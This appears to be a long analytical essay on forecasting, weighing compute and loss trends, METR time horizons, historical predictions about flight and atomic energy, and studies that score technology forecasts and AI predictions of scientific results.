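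Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted. Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and not just from more compute, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, which helps to explain the overestimates. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a company needs only a ninth of the compute to reach the same loss. Anyone who infers its compute from its models' performance, while ignoring the better algorithms, will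 overestimate it by a factor of nine.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to the 0.76 that a recent model reached would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

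Some of this contrast may come from how the progress was measured. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspected an artefact, and that others worried about a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. That change could have hidden some of the earlier progress, but it can't have caused the drop in 2026. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

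### Why a known loss does not give a known ability

If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.91 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%. This seemingly modest improvement accompanied a large change in ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason usefully step by step, while the model at 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it had not been clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

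Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. Extending the trend therefore gives an estimate of when OpenAI will reach the range, but not of when any particular ability will appear.

Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. According to Kaplan's figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had the lowest, and so best, loss of the three, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

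Even without reinforcement learning, a smooth improvement in prediction can produce a sudden jump in a test score. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. With 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and with 99% accuracy, about 90% of the time. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) showed that many apparently sudden abilities looked gradual when answers received partial credit. Partial credit helps forecasters see progress before the jump, but it means little for some achievements, such as a mathematical proof, which a single false step invalidates.

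Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast for a different reason. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model's score depends both on how much probability it gives the right answer and on how it divides probability among the wrong answers listed. The probabilities of those wrong answers don't change with scale in any simple way.

Test scores also have a ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% a year later. A straight line through those two points reaches 101% by 2025. The best scores instead levelled off at around 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

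Forecasters can do better over short periods by first predicting a general measure of ability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted models' overall ratings from their release dates, then used the ratings to predict scores on particular tests. In February 2025 it forecast that the best AI agents would fix 87% of the software bugs in one test by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November 2025. But the forecast was for an existing test that models could already partly solve, and most breakthroughs have no such test.

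### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in California, measures ability in a unit that is easier to connect with work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks and records how long they take. For each AI it then fits a curve of the form

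P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the time a person needs and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are for people. The AI itself usually finishes much sooner.

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026 it had reached 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). In May 2026 METR added the newer Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable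 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a doubling time of four months and continued exponential growth in some abilities. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Doubling the horizon doesn't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimates can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably.

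AI's time horizon is much shorter on real work than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Real tasks are messier, and the people who normally do them already know the project, so they work faster than METR's contractors.

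Still, performance on real work is also improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on research tasks that take two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though the rate ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

### From a curve to a named achievement

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster must decide how long a task the achievement amounts to. If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it will reach length H in

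d × log₂(H/h) months.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the horizon is 2 hours and doubles every 6 months, and the achievement is equivalent to a task of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon must grow by a factor of 83.5, or 6.4 doublings, which takes about 38 months. If the achievement is instead equivalent to a task ten times as long, the wait is about 20 months longer.

A tenfold mistake about the difficulty shifts the formula's date by less than two years, because the horizon grows so quickly. Naam's 33-fold gap between tests and real work is about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. That assumes the horizon grows as fast on real work as on tests, but Naam found that at OpenAI the horizon on real work grew considerably more slowly between June and October.

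Choosing H is much harder for a discovery than for a software project. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody knows how long a proof should take one person, or whether extra time would help someone who lacks the right idea. Fermat's Last Theorem took Wiles about eight years, but only after other mathematicians had connected it to a different conjecture. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to estimate the remaining hours of work without knowing what approach the proof would take.

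The 50% standard can also be too strict. If a computer can check the answers, an AI can make many attempts and needs to succeed only once. With a 1% chance on each of 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one success, so it could complete a task well before its horizon reaches the task's length. But attempts are rarely independent. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, failed every time on about a third of the tasks near that length.

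### Do trends differ in kind from laws?

Popper warned against treating trends as laws, and *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (Vaden Masrani, 2021) applies that warning to forecasts of advanced AI. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the laws of physics hold everywhere and always. A trend, such as a child's yearly growth, holds only while certain conditions last and can stop at any time.

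Masrani was answering Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that climate and AI forecasts differ only in degree, since both extend trends under stated assumptions. People can predict how warm the Earth will get if emissions continue at their present rate, and what computing power equal to a brain's will cost if Moore's law continues. Daniel added that nobody can plan for 2100 using only the predictable parts of the climate problem, because the harm will also depend on future technology and politics.

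Masrani replied that climate scientists rely on physical laws, such as the greenhouse effect and the rule for how much water vapour warm air can hold, and asked what the corresponding laws for AI were. This is his best point. Physics gives a range of warming for a given amount of carbon dioxide. A scaling law does give a model's loss for a given amount of compute, but it is an observed regularity without the theory and independent tests that support the greenhouse effect. No comparable law predicts a specific ability from the loss.

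Daniel is right about the other half of a climate forecast, though. The amount of carbon dioxide in 2100 depends on what people invent and decide, which no law of physics determines. Masrani also accepts that people can extrapolate trends, but not arbitrarily far, so the two disagree partly about how far ahead a trend can be extended. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives one way to set that limit, because a forecaster can see when the error bars have become too wide to be useful.

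Trends can stop. The clock speeds of computer processors rose for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. A forecaster who had extended both trends would have been about right on transistors but badly wrong on clock speed. Both trends had decades of data behind them, so a long record alone didn't show which would last.

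### How often trends jump

Progress can also jump ahead of a trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps. It counted an advance as a discontinuity if it delivered at least ten years of progress at the previous rate in one step, and as a large discontinuity if it delivered more than a century's worth. It found ten events that clearly qualified as large discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the atomic bomb and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials.

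Large jumps came about once in every thousand years of a trend's history, and jumps of any size about once in a hundred. That suggests a chance of roughly 1% per decade for a large jump and 10% for any jump. The chances are probably lower for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts looked mainly at trends that people had suggested might contain a jump. The survey also doesn't cover how often trends stop, which was Masrani's main concern.

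By this standard, even OpenAI's recent improvement is not a discontinuity. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 equalled almost seven years of progress at the old rate, and it came in several steps. A change in the rate of progress can still matter a great deal to a forecaster. If the rate rises, half the progress that a steady trend would make over the next two years may arrive within months, and forecasters often miss such changes.

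AI seems to have sped up its own development more than one forecaster expected. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The two figures measure slightly different things, and METR attributed most but not all of the change to AI. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that outsiders can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the published report.

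The atomic bomb is a clear example of a breakthrough that forecasters could not have predicted by extending a trend. Chemists had been making explosives slightly more powerful for centuries, so a forecaster who extended their progress from 1933 would have expected slightly better chemical explosives in 1945. Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had a reason from physics to expect something far more powerful if an element existed that could sustain the reaction.

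## How past forecasts of inventions and discoveries turned out

Szilard's reasoning did not persuade the leading physicists of his time. Their dismissals of atomic energy are now among the most quoted wrong forecasts in science, often alongside experts' doubts about aeroplanes. These accounts are broadly true, but several of the forecasts were more sensible than they look in a list of famous mistakes.

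### Fifty years from flight

Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908 that he had predicted to his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903, and Wilbur said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. Testifying in a patent case in 1912, he remembered predicting that nobody would fly within their lifetimes. Both versions are recollections, so the exact figure is doubtful.

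Wilbur Wright had good reason to be gloomy in the summer of 1901, because the brothers' new glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. His estimate was obsolete within months, because in the autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of many wing shapes themselves, and used the results to design a much better glider for 1902.

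Simon Newcomb, the astronomer who had corrected the figure for Mercury's orbit, published his doubts about flight in two magazine articles, one in 1901 and the other eight weeks before the Wrights flew. One of his arguments was that a large flying machine is harder to keep up than a small one, because doubling every dimension gives the wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy. The arithmetic is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine needs to fly only about 41% faster, and engines were getting lighter.

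Newcomb thought the twentieth century might well find forces that would let people fly from continent to continent, but he doubted that anyone could do it with steel, cloth and wire, driven by steam or electricity. The Wrights' aeroplane was made of spruce, cloth and wire and had a 12-horsepower petrol engine.

### "Moonshine"

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed or bounced away, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

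Szilard later recalled that a newspaper report of the speech had annoyed him, and that he thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a London street. He planned to use neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus easily. James Chadwick had discovered them the year before in Rutherford's laboratory.

In December 1934, Einstein told reporters in Pittsburgh that splitting atoms by bombardment was like shooting at birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Earlier that year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split some of its atoms, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements.

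Even Szilard lost hope in the chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent on it, that there no longer seemed any point in keeping the patent. The Berlin chemists were finishing their paper on uranium at the time. A month later Szilard sent a telegram asking the Admiralty to disregard the letter.

Early in 1939, when physicists knew that uranium could be split, Isidor Rabi asked Fermi how likely a chain reaction was. By Szilard's account, Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant by remote, said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it was the chance of dying. Fermi's team started the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. His forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but he had not called a chain reaction impossible, and he began experiments on the question within weeks.

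### What the stories can support

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, used the Wright and Fermi cases in 2017 to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough may think it is far off shortly before they achieve it. In his view, "fifty years" often means only that the forecaster can't see how to solve the problem, which feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. He added that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so someone with average knowledge of the field is even less likely to foresee it.

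This explanation fits Wilbur Wright and Szilard well. It fits Fermi less well, because he gave a probability and then investigated. (Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said "fifty years" about nuclear power in 1940, but said he had lost the source.) The cases also can't show how often breakthroughs surprise insiders, because Yudkowsky chose achievements that arrived soon after somebody had called them distant. He acknowledged that people had also said flight was decades away when that was true.

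Some breakthroughs should come early even if every forecaster is right about the odds. Suppose experts name 100 goals, each with a constant yearly chance of success and an average wait of fifty years. About four will be reached within two years, since 1 − e^(−2/50) is about 0.04. Those four forecasts will seem as badly wrong as Wilbur Wright's, and hardly anyone will remember the other 96.

Hilbert's lecture of about 1920 is more useful in one respect, because he ranked three goals. He expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved first, then Fermat's Last Theorem, and then the transcendence of 2^√2. The proofs came in the reverse order. The transcendence of 2^√2 was proved in 1930 and Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with AI. Hilbert was far too pessimistic about 2^√2 and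 more than eighty years too optimistic about the Riemann hypothesis.

A random ranking of three problems would be exactly backwards one time in six, so the result doesn't show that Hilbert's judgement was worse than guessing. But people can't have preserved the story only because the whole order came out backwards, since mathematicians had settled only one of the three problems when Constance Reid published the story in her 1970 biography.

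Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, tried to classify such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, which is how Clarke classed Newcomb's mistake, the forecaster has all the important facts but refuses to accept where they lead. In a failure of imagination, as with Rutherford, an essential fact is still missing and the forecaster doesn't allow for it. The two are much easier to tell apart afterwards. In 1933, for example, nobody could have known whether the missing fact about uranium existed.

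Clarke also separated inventions that people had long expected from those that nobody had imagined. *Welcome to the Future* lists the expected ones, which include flying machines, submarines, telephones and robots, but also immortality, invisibility and teleportation. X-rays were among the unexpected ones. People can therefore name a goal centuries in advance, but naming it is no evidence that anyone will reach it.

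### Forecasts that came true

Le Verrier correctly predicted the planet Neptune and Mendeleev the element gallium, each from a theory that already worked. By 1886, chemists had also found two more elements that Mendeleev predicted, scandium and germanium. In old age he made a less well-known and mistaken prediction of two elements lighter than hydrogen, one of which he took to be the ether. Eric Scerri, a historian of chemistry, counts about as many failures as successes among all the elements Mendeleev predicted.

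In May 1961, President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Only one American had been to space by then, on a 15-minute flight. Astronauts landed in July 1969. Scientists could already calculate the journey using Newton's laws, rockets already existed, and NASA's budget peaked at more than 4% of federal spending. Kennedy's proposal was a commitment as well as a forecast, and he could help make it come true.

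Physicists proposed the Higgs boson, a particle connected with how other particles get their mass, in 1964 and found it in 2012. They had an unusually strong reason to expect a discovery. Without the Higgs or something else that played the same role, their equations gave impossible probabilities, greater than 1, for some collisions at energies the new collider near Geneva could explore. The collider was therefore very likely to find either the Higgs or a replacement for it.

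Gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that follow from general relativity, were also a clearly defined target. In 2004 the bookmaker Ladbrokes offered odds of 500 to 1 against anyone detecting them by 2010, which implies a chance of 0.2%. After a rush of bets, it cut the odds to below 10 to 1. Early bettors may well have been right that 0.2% was far too low, but they lost because the first detection came in September 2015. Kip Thorne, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the detection, also lost a bet he made in 1981 that somebody would detect the waves by 2000.

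Most of these successes had a theory that described the target, and the modern ones also had large sums of money behind them. Other forecasts had both and still did not come true on time. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Fusion was known to power the Sun, and governments spent heavily on it, but no experiment got more energy out of a fusion fuel than lasers had delivered to it until 2022. Physicists also hoped that the collider that found the Higgs would find the extra particles implied by a theory called supersymmetry. It had not found them by 2016, when those who had bet on supersymmetry in Copenhagen conceded and paid in cognac. The known equations had required something like the Higgs at the collider's energies, but they had not required supersymmetry.

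### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

Examples like these can support either side. Muehlhauser (2019) observes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible cite forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it is hopeless cite embarrassing ones. It is fairer to score a whole set of forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

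In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. About 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

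A 45% success rate is hard to judge, because many of the forecasts were bold and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 what they expected. But Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, so they presumably gave each of the main hundred more than an 83% chance. If they gave each one 92%, their Brier score was about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

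Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant only that most of the innovations had roughly a 65 to 90% chance, but they were overconfident even on that reading.

The US Defense Department paid for a larger series of studies. The first, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), compared different forecasting methods and time horizons. Carie Mullins, a team member, extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the researchers took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess.

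*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. It counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, so each statement received between four and ten assessments. A technology counted as achieved if anyone in the world had fully tested it, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, and the judges could give partial credit.

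| Forecasts | Number checked | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations for 2000 (Albright) | 100 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 310, including the row below | Event within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% |
| Technology, 11 or more years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | See above | Event within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% |
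| Many subjects, 10 or more years ahead (Mullins) | 435 | Event within 30% of the predicted wait | 35% |
| Military technology for 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | 81 | Available by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti measured how often a predicted technology had arrived by the deadline, while Fye measured how often forecasters got the date roughly right. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain robot in 2020, and they had it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as a success because the robot existed by 2020. Fye would count it as a failure because the robot did not arrive within seven and a half years of 2020.

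Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge. They turned statements that something might be possible if research went well into plain predictions that it would happen, which probably made some forecasters look bolder than they were. The forecasters didn't all agree. One predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have laser weapons by 2020, while others predicted a laser that could shoot down aircraft. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeats the claim of 76% or better and recommends such forecasts to NATO planners.

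Japan has the longest-running official forecasting programme. Since 1971 the government has surveyed thousands of experts roughly every five years with the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Later reviews counted about two-thirds of the developments in the 1971 survey as realised at least in part, but fewer than a third as fully realised, so the survey's success rate depends on whether partly realised developments count.

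### How much depends on the judge

The charity executive Holden Karnofsky wanted to test people who were not famous for being right about the future, so he commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein (Karnofsky 2022, *The track record of futurists seems fine*). Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction, and found hundreds of predictions. It gave two points for a clear success, one for a near miss or an ambiguous case, and none for a failure. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to extrapolate from.

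Karnofsky assessed predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and found Asimov and Clarke right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Asimov impressed him most, with correct predictions that were often detailed and far from obvious. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that people would not achieve things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", but admitted that he had no benchmark for this and that other readers might reasonably disagree.

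The software engineer Dan Luu checked the predictions of the futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found that all had poor records. He used the list so that he couldn't choose futurists for their success. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% accuracy and Ray Kurzweil at 7%. A widely repeated article had credited Kurzweil with 86%, but Luu checked the same list of predictions that the article cited, so the difference must come mostly from how strictly each judge read them.

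Language models may make it easier to compare judges. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, in early 2025, Spicer asked a language model to find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave seven of those ten the same score. The trial was very small, but it shows that Arb's results don't depend entirely on Arb's own scorers. The model was generally harsher, though, so a different judge could still produce a lower success rate.

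Muehlhauser gives several reasons why old forecasts are hard to judge. Many are too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check because nobody kept the right statistics. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and most had little reason to expect anyone to check their work.

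Difficulty is an even bigger problem, because someone can reach 100% accuracy by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, and explained that Caplan mostly bets against other people's unlikely claims. Researchers can correct for difficulty by comparing forecasts with how a simple rule or an ordinary member of the public would have done on the same questions, but old forecasts seldom came with such a comparison. Fye and Mullins used random guesses as a baseline, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that baseline convincing.

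### Experts, trends and computers

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. People predicted a technology's effects less accurately than the technology itself.

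Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but forecasters who used numerical methods were better at predicting when events would happen. This makes sense if experts know which projects are feasible and measured trends show how fast a field is moving.

In Mullins's later study, 48% of forecasts from numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from expert opinion. But all 61 expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report. It included a prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. Half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA document. The gap may therefore reflect these two documents more than a general difference between expert and trend forecasts.

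Luu, by contrast, concluded that the better forecasters he studied, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. But he chose them from memory because they had done well, so he couldn't tell how many equally knowledgeable people had done badly.

The studies agree most clearly that forecasts about computing did better than those in other fields. Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computing and communications to be correct, and fewer than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing getting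 steadily cheaper and more capable, and only had to assume that this would continue.

The economist John Kay looked back at Kahn and Wiener's list and argued that someone who extended the progress of the mid-1960s in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than people got, including undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. They would have expected too little only in electronics. A forecaster in 1967 therefore needed to know which of several fast trends would last.

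### Too early or too late?

Wilbur Wright, Newcomb, Rutherford and Einstein each thought an achievement was further off than it was, but in larger studies, Fye and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

Researchers can measure how early or late a forecast was only once the event has happened. Suppose 100 inventions were predicted for 2000, and 20 came early, 20 came late and 60 have still not come. The 40 dates that can be checked would show no bias, but most of the 100 forecasts would be too early or, if the invention never arrives, simply wrong. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted had not appeared by 2000. So people who draw up long lists of future inventions probably expect too much too soon, even though the dates of the inventions that did arrive look balanced.

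The famous mistakes tend to be dismissals instead, partly because of who was speaking. People who compile lists of future inventions pick the ones they find promising, whereas Newcomb and Rutherford were responding to other people's hopes. A dismissal also becomes famous only if it is soon proved wrong, so nobody quotes the physicists who correctly doubted in 1955 that fusion power was twenty years away.

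Forecasters can also get the date wrong by mixing up the stages of an invention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people who jump between the time scales on which technologies are developed and put to use. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 was correct, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong, and they are still not commonplace.

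All these studies start with predictions, so they leave out inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work, because an army that prepares for every predicted weapon can still lose to an unexpected one.

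## Controlled tests of forecasting scientific results

Researchers can test forecasting by starting from discoveries instead of predictions. They collect recently published results and ask people or AI systems to predict them without seeing the answers. This is fairly easy with an AI, because its training data end at a known date and the researchers can use only papers published after it. All the forecasters answer the same questions, so nobody can pick out only the predictions that became famous, and the researchers can compare the scores with those expected from guessing.

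These tests have a different weakness. They need hundreds of questions, so most of the questions are about ordinary findings, not breakthroughs. Someone who knows the answer also has to write each question, so the tests can't include the questions that Rescher thought future science would raise and that nobody can yet ask.

### Predicting how an experiment turned out

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models and a group of human experts on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from studies published after March 2025. One experiment compared how readily two kinds of capuchin monkey fed close together and how well they opened puzzle boxes. Forecasters chose among four possible outcomes, and the correct one was that white-faced capuchins were less tolerant of each other and worse at the puzzles. Other questions asked for a number or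 a written explanation.

The models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions. The experts, most of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own fields and were right on about 20%. The experts did worst in chemistry, at 9%. These scores are low partly because 60% of the questions gave no options to choose from. Guessing on the other 40% would have scored about 10% overall.

Forecasters also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

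The 80% group must have been small, because the experts averaged only 20%. If they got at least 5% right everywhere else, it made up at most a fifth of their answers. Identifying that fifth is still valuable. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time on a fifth of the questions and 5% of the time on the rest. Giving every answer a 20% chance of being right produces a Brier score of 0.16. Giving 80% to the first group and 5% to the rest improves the score to 0.07 for the same answers.

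The models also did better on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible, so the ratings must have reflected something about the questions themselves, not just the experts' own knowledge. Sehwag and colleagues describe the feasible questions as those whose outcomes follow from established principles. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was of this kind.

This is good evidence that experts can recognise the limits of their foresight, at least for an experiment that somebody has already designed. It is much weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because the experts knew exactly what the researchers had measured, whereas Rutherford in 1933 didn't know which experiment mattered.

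AI looked better on an earlier test, BrainBench. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues took the abstracts of 200 recent neuroscience papers and changed the results in each to make a plausible but false version. Human experts picked the real abstract 63% of the time, and language models averaged 81%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from SciPredict.

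The models in BrainBench were also more accurate when they were more confident. Luo's team measured confidence by how much more probability a model assigned to one version than to the other, while SciPredict used the models' own ratings of their confidence. A model's internal probabilities may therefore contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence does not.

### Which approach, whether and when

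*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, CUSP, built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Its four kinds of question required a model to predict whether an advance would happen by a certain date, choose which approach would achieve it, propose its own method, or predict when the advance would happen.

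One of the advances involved a compound that acts on the body's opioid receptors in an unusual way. In December 2025 researchers reported that it made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice, without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted that this would not happen by the end of 2025. It also chose the wrong mechanism from a list of four and gave November 2029 as the most likely date.

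GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%, and all six models easily beat guessing. They did less well when they had to propose a method themselves. An AI judge gave their proposals between 4.8 and 6.0 out of 10 for how workable they were, but GPT-5.4, the best of the models, got only 3.3 for how closely its proposals matched what the scientists had done. Several methods may produce the same result, and the models often proposed one that the scientists hadn't used.

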